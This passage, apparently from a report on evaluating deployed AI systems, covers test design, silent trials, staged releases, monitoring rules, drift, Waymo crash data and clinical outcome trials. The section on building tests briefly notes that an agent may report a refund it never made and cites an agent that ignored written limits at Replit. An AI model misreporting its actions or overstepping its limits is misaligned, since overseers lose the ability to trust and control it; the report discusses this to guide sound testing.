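These results describe common practice and can't prove that the limits caused the success. The researchers found many participants through their own professional networks, and they did not study a comparable group of failed deployments, which may have had the same limits. Models have also improved since 2025, so some teams may now allow longer runs. Still, the explanation is plausible, because a read-only agent can't delete a database even if its reasoning is bad. Human review is a less certain protection, because people may stop checking carefully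 after a long series of good outputs.

Limits also reduce the labour an agent saves. If an agent stops every five steps, people have to spend time reviewing its work, and a buyer should include that time when comparing the agent with the existing process.

### Predicting results on untested tasks

No pilot can include every task, so a way to predict results on the missing ones would be valuable. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) proposes to do this by measuring underlying abilities. The paper compares this to high jumping, where knowing that an athlete can clear two metres is a better guide to the next jump than knowing that the athlete cleared 85% of past bars of unrecorded height.

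Two language models rated about 19,500 benchmark questions from 0 to 5 on how much each required abilities such as language, memory and planning. The researchers used the questions that six AI systems got right and wrong to estimate each system's level on eight groups of abilities. In six kinds of job, 410 employees picked the five abilities that mattered most for each of their main activities and divided 100 points among those five. A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its ability levels, weighted by the employees' points.

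The researchers checked the first half of the method on 20 simulated systems whose abilities they knew. The estimates matched the true levels fairly well, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.92 depending on the ability. But the researchers used the same statistical model to generate the simulated answers and to analyse them, so the check shows that the calculation works if the model is right, not whether real tasks fit the model. The study did not compare suitability scores with how well any system did at actual work.

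A more basic problem is that the employees rated how much an ability matters to a task, not how much of it the task needs. Planning may matter as much for arranging a meeting of five people as for arranging a conference of 500. The two tasks would then get the same score, even if an agent could arrange only the meeting. In the high-jump comparison, this is like knowing that the event is a high jump but not how high the bar is. Prunty and colleagues accept that their scores compare systems and don't give a system's chance of success.

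The results also give little help in choosing between tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on all 18 activities, from coding to building rapport, and the order of the other systems changed little. The tests were mostly text, and the systems lacked the tools and added memory that deployed agents usually have. A company could reasonably use the method to decide what to pilot first, as the researchers intend, but a high score should not be a reason to skip the pilot for a task that could do harm.

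### Building the test from a list of tasks

The test should start from a list of every kind of request the agent could receive, which a company can draw from several months of emails, calls or tickets. For each kind, the team records how often it comes up and the worst harm a mistake could plausibly cause. The team then weights each kind by its frequency when calculating the overall success rate, and sets a stricter standard where the potential harm is greater. A rare but dangerous kind of request needs at least as many test cases as a common one, even though a random sample of tickets would contain very few.

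The team then draws real cases of each kind and writes each one in five ways, imitating the phrasing, typing errors and omissions in real customers' messages. It runs the agent on a copy of the company's systems, so that a mistaken refund costs nothing. It scores each run by what changed in the records, because an agent may report a refund it never made. The team should also test with the same model, settings and tools the service will use.

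In this invented example, a shop that sells kitchen appliances tests 50 cases of each kind:

| Request | Share of requests | Worst plausible harm | Right on the first version | Right on all five versions | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 50% | Annoyed customer | 49 | 47 | Agent acts alone |
| New delivery date | 25% | Missed delivery | 46 | 40 | Agent acts after the customer confirms the date |
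| Refund | 20% | Lost money | 38 | 26 | Agent drafts, staff approve |
| Account deletion | 5% | Permanent loss of records | 30 | 15 | Out of bounds |

A pilot of order-status requests alone would have shown a 98% success rate. Across all four kinds of request, weighted by frequency, the agent gets 90% of cases right on the first version and 79% right in all five versions. Most of the weakness is in refunds and deletions, where mistakes do the most harm.

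If a case succeeds with some wordings and fails with others, the team can rerun one wording several times to see whether the wording or chance made the difference. These reruns don't replace testing more cases, though. Even if 50 different cases all succeed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%.

If account deletion is out of bounds, the agent should have no tool that can delete an account. A written instruction is not enough, as Lemkin's experience with Replit showed. The team should also send the agent forbidden requests, including ones hidden inside permitted ones. For example, if a customer asks for a new delivery date and the removal of an old account, the agent should change the date and hand the rest to staff. Requests that fit none of the four kinds should also go to staff until the team has tested enough of them to add a fifth row.

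## Running on live cases, releasing in stages and monitoring

Stored test cases, even carefully selected ones, may not reproduce the problems of live data, which can arrive late, with missing fields or in a new file format. Silent running exposes a system to live data at little risk, because the system processes real cases as they come in but nobody sees or acts on its output. Medical researchers call this a silent trial or shadow mode.

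### A silent trial in Toronto

In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe testing a model at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. The model uses ultrasound images to predict whether an infant's swollen kidney will need surgery. Good predictions could spare some infants painful tests and bring others to surgery sooner.

| Test | Kidneys | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
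|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the original images | About 330 | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 523 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same cases, after a change to the image files | 523 | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 711 | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney. The researchers noticed that the new patients were younger and that more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but giving the model this information raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Most of the problem was the file format. The original images were JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs, some of them unprocessed. Saving the new images as JPEGs restored most of the performance.

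The last row is the fairest estimate of how the model would perform in use, because the researchers had used the first trial's cases to find and fix the fault. The threshold still needed local adjustment, as with the sepsis models. The researchers had meant it to catch 90% of the kidneys that needed surgery, but on live cases it caught 99% and wrongly flagged almost half of those that didn't need it.

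### How to run a system silently

The team first connects the system to the live data feed, not to a copy that someone tidies up overnight. For every case, including those where the system gives no output, the team logs the time, the software version, the data available at that moment and any output.

The people handling the live cases must not see the AI system's output. In Toronto, doctors treated patients as usual while a separate research team recorded the system's predictions. Hiding the output avoids a problem in Google's AMIE study, where the system's suggestions may have influenced the diagnoses that researchers scored it against.

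The team then waits for the outcomes, such as whether each child had surgery. If the team needs a new threshold, it can choose one using the first half of the cases and measure performance on the second half.

The team should write down the pass mark before the trial starts. Suppose a clinic will accept a tool for reading referral letters only if it fails on fewer than 2% of them. It could set the pass mark at no more than 12 failures in 1,000 letters. Passing would then be good evidence that the tool is reliable enough, since a tool that fails 2% of the time would pass less than 5% of the time. A tool that fails 1% of the time would pass about four times in five. To reject fewer good tools without accepting more bad ones, the clinic would need a longer trial.

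How long a silent trial must run depends on how common the outcome is, as it did for sepsis. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* found that silent trials of models that predict deterioration in hospital patients lasted from two weeks to ten months, averaging 4.4 months.

Standards for silent trials are still weak. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) identifies the lack of local evidence on how medical AI performs as a major gap. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found only 18 studies of medical AI after its development that met its criteria. It also cites a 2026 review of silent trials that found inconsistent terms and reporting, and no formal guidance. A buyer told that a product passed a silent trial should therefore ask for the pass mark, the number of cases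 and the share of cases in which the product gave no output.

### What silent running cannot test

Silent running can't show how people will respond to the output. Nurses may ignore a correct alarm because the previous ten were false, or a doctor may accept a wrong answer that they would have caught without the system. The output may also appear on a screen that nobody opens during a busy shift.

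Running a system silently on live cases works poorly for systems that hold conversations or take a series of actions. A silent customer-service agent can draft a reply to each customer's first message, and the team can compare the draft with what staff wrote. But the customer's second message responds to the staff member, so the team can't know how the agent's own conversation would have continued. Such agents need tests with real users and on a copy of the company's systems before a supervised release.

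There is also an ethical problem if the hidden output appears to show that someone is in danger. The team should decide beforehand who may look at such cases and when that person may warn staff. Cases in which someone warned staff should stay in the results and be labelled.

The next stage is a small live trial in which the system's output affects real decisions. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline by an international group of experts, lists what researchers should report about such trials in medicine, including who the users were, what training they had, how often they disagreed with the system, how their use of it changed with practice, and any changes made to the system during the trial. A buyer can ask a vendor the same questions. The guideline covers only reporting, so a study can follow it and still be badly designed.

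### Releasing in stages

A staged release starts with a few users and close human checking, then widens only if the results meet conditions the team wrote down in advance. Without written conditions, a team that has spent a year on a project will usually find a reason to continue.

An invented plan for the letter-reading tool might look like this:

| Stage | Human checking | Widen if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
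| Silent, all clinics | Raters score 1,000 letters | At most 12 failures | More than 12 failures |
| Two clinics | Staff approve every result | At most 12 failures in 1,000 new letters, and staff catch 45 of 50 planted errors | An urgent letter goes to the wrong place and nobody notices |
| Six clinics | Staff approve urgent letters, raters check 500 random letters a month | Three months without an alarm from the monitoring rule | The alarm goes off and the team can't fix the cause within two weeks |
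| All clinics | Same as for six clinics | | Same as for six clinics |

Planted errors test whether staff check what they approve. Someone must remove any that staff miss before the errors can affect a patient.

If the tool fails a stage, the team can repair it and try again on new letters.

Updates also need to be released in stages. The Belgian hospital that Yuksel describes first gives a new version of the AI assistant to a group of doctors known as "champions", who use it in their normal work for a fixed period. The hospital then releases it to everyone or rejects it. The champions have a special interest in the software, so they are good at finding faults, but their experience may not show how ordinary users will cope.

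Organizations may also have reasons other than errors to withdraw a system. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) reports that US health systems have dropped tools that patients ignored or that Epic's software made redundant. The conditions for stopping should therefore include a minimum level of use and a date for reviewing whether the tool is still worth its cost.

### Support that disappears after a pilot

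A pilot often has four kinds of help that wider use lacks:

- Enthusiasts. Volunteers tend to like new technology, and they work out how to get good results from it.
- Engineers on call. The vendor may fix a fault within hours when ten important users are waiting, but take weeks when it is one of 300 requests.
- Novelty. People explore a new tool and put up with its faults for a while.
- Close supervision. Users who know that somebody is watching may check the output more carefully and report more problems.

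After its pilot, the Belgian assistant, which runs inside Epic's record software and answers questions about patients, had a wider range of users, who used it less often on average. In the one-month pilot, 28 senior physicians had 482 conversations with it, or about 17 each. The hospital then released it to physicians, nurses and students, and 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations in just over five months, or about 3 per user per month.

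The two rates are only roughly comparable. The pilot figure covers senior physicians, while the later one includes nurses and students, who may have less need to summarise a patient's history. People also started using the assistant at different times. If they joined at an even pace, the average user had it for about half of the five months, and the later rate was closer to 6 conversations per month. The 28 pilot users also include five who soon gave up, while the 1,028 later users exclude anyone in the hospital who never tried the assistant. Use per person probably fell, but these totals don't show by how much.

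The system also changed during the pilot. For the first three weeks, the assistant could search only the hospital's own clinical documents. The complete system, which also covered medical literature and records from other hospitals, ran for only the last week. Most of the pilot therefore tested a simpler product than the one the hospital released.

None of these figures measures reliability. More than half of the later users opened the assistant at least once a week, which suggests they found it useful but not that its answers were right. The hospital also sorted conversations by purpose, judged by the first message in each, but this shows only what people asked for.

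User ratings are not much better. In the pilot, users rated 5.8% of the answers, 25 positively and 22 negatively. After the release, they rated less than 1%, 90 positively and 100 negatively. Yuksel attributes the drop to the volunteers' enthusiasm and to the Hawthorne effect, people's tendency to behave differently when they know someone is studying them.

Negative ratings fell from 2.7% of answers in the pilot to about 0.5% afterwards, most likely because most people had stopped rating answers. Among the answers that users did rate, the negative share rose from 47% to 53%. A manager who counted only complaints could wrongly conclude that the assistant had become five times better.

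Even an individual rating can mislead. One physician rated an answer positively while commenting that it described an eye operation wrongly. Another reported that the assistant had invented a statement that a patient was being considered for palliative care, but added that the statement was true and just not yet in the notes. Comments still help find faults. One user's comment that the assistant seemed unable to see pathology reports gave the hospital a possible fault to investigate.

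### A monitoring rule with numbers

To estimate how often a system fails, someone has to check a random sample of its outputs, including those nobody complained about. Suppose raters check 500 cases a month and earlier tests found a failure rate of 2%. They should expect about 10 failures a month, but the number will vary by chance. The standard deviation is √(500 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 3, so a month with 13 failures would not be unusual.

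The team might decide to investigate whenever it finds 20 or more failures in a month. If the failure rate is still 2%, this will happen in only about 0.3% of months. If the rate doubles to 4%, the expected number of failures is 20, so the team will detect the change in only about half of months. The chance of detecting it within three months is about 90%.

| Rule for starting an investigation | Chance if the rate is still 2% | Chance if the rate is 4% |
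|---|---|---|
| 20 or more failures in a month | 0.3% | 53% |
| 16 or more failures in a month | 5% | 85% |
| 45 or more failures in three months | 0.6% | 98% |

A lower trigger detects the problem sooner but causes a false alarm about once every 21 months. That may be worthwhile if an investigation takes two days and failures harm patients. The three-month total detects lasting changes well but is slow to detect sudden ones. A team can use a monthly and a three-month rule together if it accepts a few more false alarms.

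These calculations assume that failures are independent and that the 2% is correct. Pan and colleagues note that failures in the field often cluster. For example, one clinic's new letter template might cause eight failures in a week. The rule would then go off more often than the table shows, although such a cluster usually deserves attention. If the pilot found 2% but the true rate was 3% all along, the first rule would go off about once every eight months without any change in the system.

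A serious failure, such as sending one patient's record to another, should trigger an investigation at once, however few failures there were that month. The team also needs to decide who can switch the system off and what staff will do without it. El Arab and colleagues found that monitoring was more useful when hospitals linked it to a response, such as retraining the model or adding a human check.

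Published evidence on which rules work best is thin. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of 39 sources, found that a third were opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third were simulations. A hospital will probably have to adjust its rules as it learns how many false alarms they cause.

### Drift

A system can get worse even if nobody changes it, because the cases or the data change. This is called drift. The file-format problem in Toronto is a documented example that appeared between development and the silent trial. If the hospital had switched formats a year after launch, the same fault could have reached patients, and the model would have started recommending surgery for every swollen kidney.

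The studies that El Arab and colleagues reviewed linked drift to new mixes of patients, different laboratory tests, scanners from other manufacturers and the COVID-19 pandemic. But one team ran a model for guiding blood tests, using live data and hiding its output from doctors, and the model's performance stayed stable even though conditions in the hospital changed.

Some changes show up in the system's inputs or outputs before anyone knows the outcomes. A team can track the average age of patients, the share of missing fields, the file types and the share of cases that the system flags. In Toronto, a jump to 100% in the share of flagged kidneys would have revealed the fault on the first day, long before anyone knew which children needed surgery. A change in these measures doesn't prove that the system has become less accurate, but it is a reason to check more cases.

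Monitoring can also make a model look less reliable than it is. Suppose a sepsis alert leads a nurse to call a doctor, who treats the patient so early that sepsis never develops. The records will show an alert without sepsis, which looks like a false alarm. One study in the review found that this effect can make a successful model appear to get worse. If a hospital retrained the model on those records, it could stop flagging patients like the ones it had helped.

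### Waymo and the argument from exposure

A count of failures means little without the amount of use, which engineers call exposure. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent company, has unusually strong data on both. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and had about 180 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,020 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 for human drivers by the same estimate.

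Waymo estimated the human figures from police records, adding an allowance for unreported injury crashes and adjusting for the parts of each city where its cars drive. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by a safety institute that US insurers fund, found a similar reduction in injury crashes, 81% over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. For all crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police, the reduction was 68%. It ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where Waymo's cars had driven few miles, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

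IIHS could calculate these rates only because Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for the other companies. The institute concluded that the current data collection system can't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

Measuring rare failures takes a huge amount of use. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Human drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the rule of three divides 3 by that rate to get the distance. One hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it. A single death would raise the requirement to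 about 435 million miles. Injury crashes are much more common, so at the human rate Waymo uses, under a million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars had no more injury crashes than human drivers.

Waymo's record strongly supports the claim that its cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers on the streets where they have driven, but it provides much less evidence about other conditions. The human crash rates in the comparison exclude freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped.

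On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and one had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. The department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every market, its second halt to freeway service in California that year. Waymo says no collisions or injuries resulted, so these incidents would not have appeared in its injury statistics.

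The ban is consistent with the 82% figure because the two concern different roads and different failures. The strength of the evidence on construction zones depends on how many closures the cars have met. A car that has handled 30 freeway closures correctly could still fail at up to about 10% of them, however many million miles it has driven elsewhere.

Waymo had released freeway driving in stages, and it was available in only five of the company's 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This limited the number of people at risk, and the company could withdraw freeway rides without stopping its service on city streets. Before restarting, it could set a pass mark specifically for closures. If its cars handled 299 varied closures without a failure, on a test track or with a human driver ready to take over, that would be enough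 to show a failure rate below 1% at closures like those.

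## Testing whether use of the system improves outcomes

A system can work reliably on live cases and still leave people no better off. In an invented example, 100 patients a year die of sepsis at a hospital, and a new model would flag 60 of them. Doctors are already treating 30 of these patients, and for another 10 the alert comes too late for treatment to work. Staff act on 12 of the remaining 20 alerts, and earlier treatment saves three patients. The model has 60% sensitivity, but using it reduces deaths by 3%. If false alarms lead to unnecessary drugs, the resulting harm may offset some of that gain.

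*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, developed AI Consult, a language-model tool that checks clinicians' notes for possible errors. The first version gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often disregarded correct advice. The second version ran the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable taking it back. The tool now runs each time the clinician finishes a section of the record.

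Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much an alert will help. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two randomised trials of sepsis alerts. At a Thai hospital, a model with an AUROC of 0.93 reduced the median time from triage to antibiotics by only four minutes, from 50 to 46, because staff there were already quick. In a US emergency department, an alert that also notified a pharmacist reduced the median time from arrival to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. That alert came from Epic's original sepsis model, which performed badly in Michigan. The trial had only 598 patients at one centre, and nobody has shown the same gain elsewhere.

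### Three ways to compare outcomes

The easiest test is to compare outcomes before and after a site starts using the system. Its main weakness is that outcomes often change for other reasons. Suppose better training has been lowering a hospital's sepsis death rate by half a percentage point every quarter, from 12.0% to 11.5%, 11.0% and 10.5%. In January the hospital switches on an alert that has no effect, and the rate falls to 10.0% and then 9.5% over the next two quarters. The average rate was 11.25% before the alert and 9.75% after it, so the alert seems to have cut the death rate by 1.5 percentage points.

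An analyst who extended the old trend would have forecast 10.0% and 9.5% and found no benefit. But the forecast would be wrong if the training had stopped working in December, or if patients had been sicker that winter.

A randomised trial avoids the need for a forecast. If the hospital gives the alert to a randomly chosen half of its wards, the training lowers the death rate in both halves, so the difference between them is about zero. Researchers testing an advice tool usually randomise wards or clinicians instead of patients, because doctors would remember what the tool taught them when treating patients assigned to go without it. This design requires more patients, since people treated by the same doctor tend to have similar results.

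In a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually gets the system, but the sites start in random order. This suits a hospital that has decided to install an alert everywhere but can't do it all at once. The analysis needs care because outcomes can also change over time for other reasons. In the invented example below, two groups of wards each treat 1,000 patients per period while a pandemic pushes up the death rate.

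| Deaths per 1,000 patients | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20 | 24 (alert on) | 32 (alert on) |
| Group B | 20 | 30 | 32 (alert on) |

Across all periods, 70 of the 3,000 patients without the alert died, compared with 88 of the 3,000 with it, so the alert looks harmful. But in period 2, when both groups faced the same conditions, the wards with the alert had 20% fewer deaths. An analysis that adjusts for the period can recover that benefit if the pandemic affected both groups about equally.

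| Design | What it rules out | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after | Permanent differences between sites | Trends, seasons, other changes made at the same time, changes in which patients count |
| Randomised trial | Trends, and differences between groups other than chance ones | Staff in one group learning from the other, a setting unlike the buyer's |
| Stepped-wedge | Trends, if the analysis models them correctly | Events that hit some sites harder than others |

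### What outcome studies of sepsis alerts support

Most studies of sepsis models measure only accuracy. In the review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, just three of 11 studies measured what happened to care or patients once the alert was in use.

The best-known result comes from TREWS, an alert system from Johns Hopkins University that monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. The researchers studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7%, when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Scientific American's headline, *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent*, presented this association as cause and effect.

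All those patients had TREWS, so the study compares quick responses with slow ones and can't show how many patients would have died without the system. Roy Adams, one of the researchers, told Freethink in *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* that the team had tried to control for as many other factors as possible. But a slow response may mean that the ward was overstretched, and patients on such wards do worse with or without an alert. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the notifications, so the 2022 studies are reasonable evidence that clinicians will use a well-designed alert, but they are weak evidence that the alert saves lives.

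Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) ran a before-and-after study of COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model built at the University of California San Diego. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compares 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before two emergency departments switched the model on with 1,152 from the 145 days after. It reports that mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower, or about 22 fewer deaths. The observed death rate fell by only 0.8 points, from 10.3% to 9.5%. The 1.9 points is the difference between the observed 9.5% and the 11.4% that a statistical model forecast for the later period without COMPOSER. More than half of the reported benefit therefore comes from assuming that the death rate would otherwise have risen from 10.3% to 11.4%.

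The forecast may be right. The alert ran from December to April, and the model adjusted for the season and for how ill patients were. But the observed drop of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance, and deaths fell significantly in only one of the two departments.

The number of patients who counted as septic also rose, from about 7.2 a day to 7.9, while deaths stayed at about 0.75 a day. If the alerts led doctors to test and treat mild cases that would previously have gone uncounted, the death rate would fall even if no lives were saved. The median severity score was the same in both periods, which is evidence against this explanation, and a busy winter could also account for the extra patients. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group from the same months. Their best supporting evidence is that patients got antibiotics sooner when nurses responded to an alert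 by saying they would notify a doctor immediately, which happened in over half of cases. But nurses may have chosen that response for patients who were obviously ill.

A preprint from May 2026, *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow*, uses a similar method to evaluate Epic's model at one health system. Once clinicians could see the model's output, 1.21% of all inpatients died, compared with an expected 1.82%. The expected figure again comes from models trained on earlier patients.

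The model is unlikely to explain all of that difference. Deaths from all causes fell by a third, and sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths, so the model would have had to prevent nearly every death that involved sepsis. Long hospital stays and antibiotic use also fell, which suggests that something else had changed. The preprint reports 86,884 encounters over about 445 days before the switch and 14,254 over 128 days after it, or 195 a day before and 111 after, so the two periods may well include different kinds of patients. The preprint provides little evidence that the model reduced deaths, although it found no sign that the model did harm.

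SCREEN, a stepped-wedge trial reported in 2025, has the strongest design of the four. Researchers randomised the order in which 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals started using a sepsis alert, over nine steps, and ran the same alert silently on wards that hadn't started. The alert used a fixed rule rather than a learned model, and went off when a patient had two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state.

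Among 60,055 patients, 3.2% died in hospital within 90 days with the alert and 3.1% without it. After adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with the alert, with a range from 7% to 23%. The unadjusted and adjusted results conflict for the reason shown in the invented wards above. The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and patients in the alert group tended to be admitted later, so 11.8% of them had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of patients in the other group.

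Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* rates the trial's internal validity as moderate, because the benefit depends on adjusting correctly for a pandemic. It also lists possible harms in the alert group: more emergency calls of the kind used for cardiac arrest, more new dialysis, and more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that thrives after antibiotics. Given SCREEN's results, it is fairly likely that a simple alert with a planned response can save some lives, but the trial can't show whether a more accurate model would save more.

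### Mammography: from computer-aided detection to AI

US regulators approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms in 1998, which marked suspicious spots on the image for a radiologist to check. Its developers had trained it on only several hundred cases, according to *Expanding Horizons*. Few clinics bought it until Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, agreed to pay more for mammograms read with such a system, as *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* explains. By 2008 radiologists were using these systems for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* puts the cost at over $400 million a year.

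The early evidence came largely from reader studies, in which radiologists interpret a prepared set of images, usually with a far higher share of cancers than a clinic would see. There, the software on its own found more cancers than radiologists did. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cancer imaging* reports that it also produced between one and two false marks per case. If the average is 1.5, a test set in which half the women have cancer will have three false marks for each cancer. In ordinary screening, where about five in 1,000 women have cancer, there would be 300 for each cancer, which gives radiologists good reason to dismiss any given mark.

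Studies of the software in clinical practice did not find that it improved outcomes. Fenton and colleagues (2007) compared community clinics with and without the software from 1998 to 2002 and found that radiologists were less accurate overall with it. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* also describes a 2011 follow-up in which the software led radiologists to recall more healthy women without finding more cancers. Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied 323,973 women and 271 radiologists from 2003 to 2009 and again found no improvement. These were not randomised trials, so clinics that bought the software could have differed from the rest, but the studies were large and their results mostly agreed. They came too late to influence clinics' decisions to buy the software. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* reports that by 2016, over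 92% of US facilities with digital mammography had such a system.

The Swedish trial of modern AI tested a different system and used it differently. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*) randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and it highlighted suspicious areas. Earlier results had shown that AI support reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

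| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Cancers that appear between screenings matter most here, because they tend to be more aggressive and radiologists missed some of them. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the 12% reduction in these cancers as established. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial's stated aim was to show that AI was at most 20% worse on this measure, and it narrowly met that aim.

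The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Women were assigned at random, so the two groups should have had about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had 420 and the other 355. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer between screenings. Part of the difference of 65 may be luck, but most of it is probably cancers that a later screening would have found or that would never have made the woman ill. The extra cancers found at screening would have raised sensitivity to 78% even if the AI group had matched the other group's 93 cancers between screenings. If AI is finding cancers a round earlier, the AI group should have fewer at the next screening. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, wants to follow the women to find out.

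Even on a cautious interpretation, AI let radiologists do much less reading without an apparent loss in quality, a better result than the old software achieved in American practice. The new system's developers had far more data, using more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. The system also saved labour by selecting which images needed a second reader, whereas American clinics had mostly used the old software to mark images for a single radiologist. A British trial had found that one radiologist with the old software did about as well as two without it, so the change of task may account for some of the difference.

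The trial was also a better test because researchers recruited women from ordinary screening, randomly assigned them to screening with or without AI, and followed them for two years. But it covered only one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. The evidence is therefore weaker for clinics that use a different product or have less experienced radiologists.

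### Colonoscopy in trials and in routine practice

Software that highlights growths during a colonoscopy performed better in randomised trials than in ordinary practice. In 2023 Hassan and colleagues pooled 21 trials and found that doctors detected adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 44% of patients with the software and 36% without it. The same year, Ladabaum and colleagues at Stanford reported no improvement after simply making the software available in ordinary practice.

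The Hawthorne effect may explain part of the gap, since doctors in a trial may look longer at whatever the software highlights. But most studies of routine practice are not randomised, so a trend could hide a real benefit or create a false one. The same caution applies to a 2025 study of Polish centres by Budzyń and colleagues, in which doctors found fewer adenomas in colonoscopies without AI after they had become used to having it. The extra adenomas found in the trials were mostly small, so nobody yet knows how many cancers the software prevents.

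### Trials of language-model tools for clinicians

Penda's tool, AI Consult, has been tested in two large studies. In the first, Korom and colleagues compared visits to clinicians with and without the tool, 39,849 in all. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. Every clinician who had the tool and answered a survey said it had improved the care they gave. The effect on patients was less clear. In the AI group, 3.8% later said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

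Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or having a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because patients in the two groups were distributed differently across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group and 9% of the other group.

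The clinicians' notes did improve. Expert reviewers were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool, so a trial that measured only the notes would have been a clear success.

The records also suggest that the benefit was lost because clinicians often didn't fully follow the advice. Experts rated 92% of 1,000 urgent warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and only 4% as unsafe to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from advice that clinicians usually followed only in part. Smaller benefits remain possible. The tool cost about four cents per patient, and the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics.

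Michigan Public (2026) describes Njeri, a Penda clinician who heard an unusual sound in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with prompting the referral that revealed a heart defect. She believes she would otherwise have sent the child home. She may be right, and a useful tool would produce such cases, but one story can't show how often they happen. The whole trial recorded only 27 hospitalisations and six deaths, too few for its results to reveal a handful of cases like this one.

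A trial at UCLA Health in early 2026 found almost the opposite pattern, in which clinicians reported less strain but seldom used the tool. Researchers randomly gave half of 284 outpatient clinicians an Epic tool that summarises patients' charts. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) reports that the clinicians with the tool had less mental workload (by 27 points on a 400-point scale) and slightly less burnout over 90 days. The tool saved 1.2 seconds per encounter. Clinicians interacted with only 14% of the summaries, and that share halved between the first month and the third.

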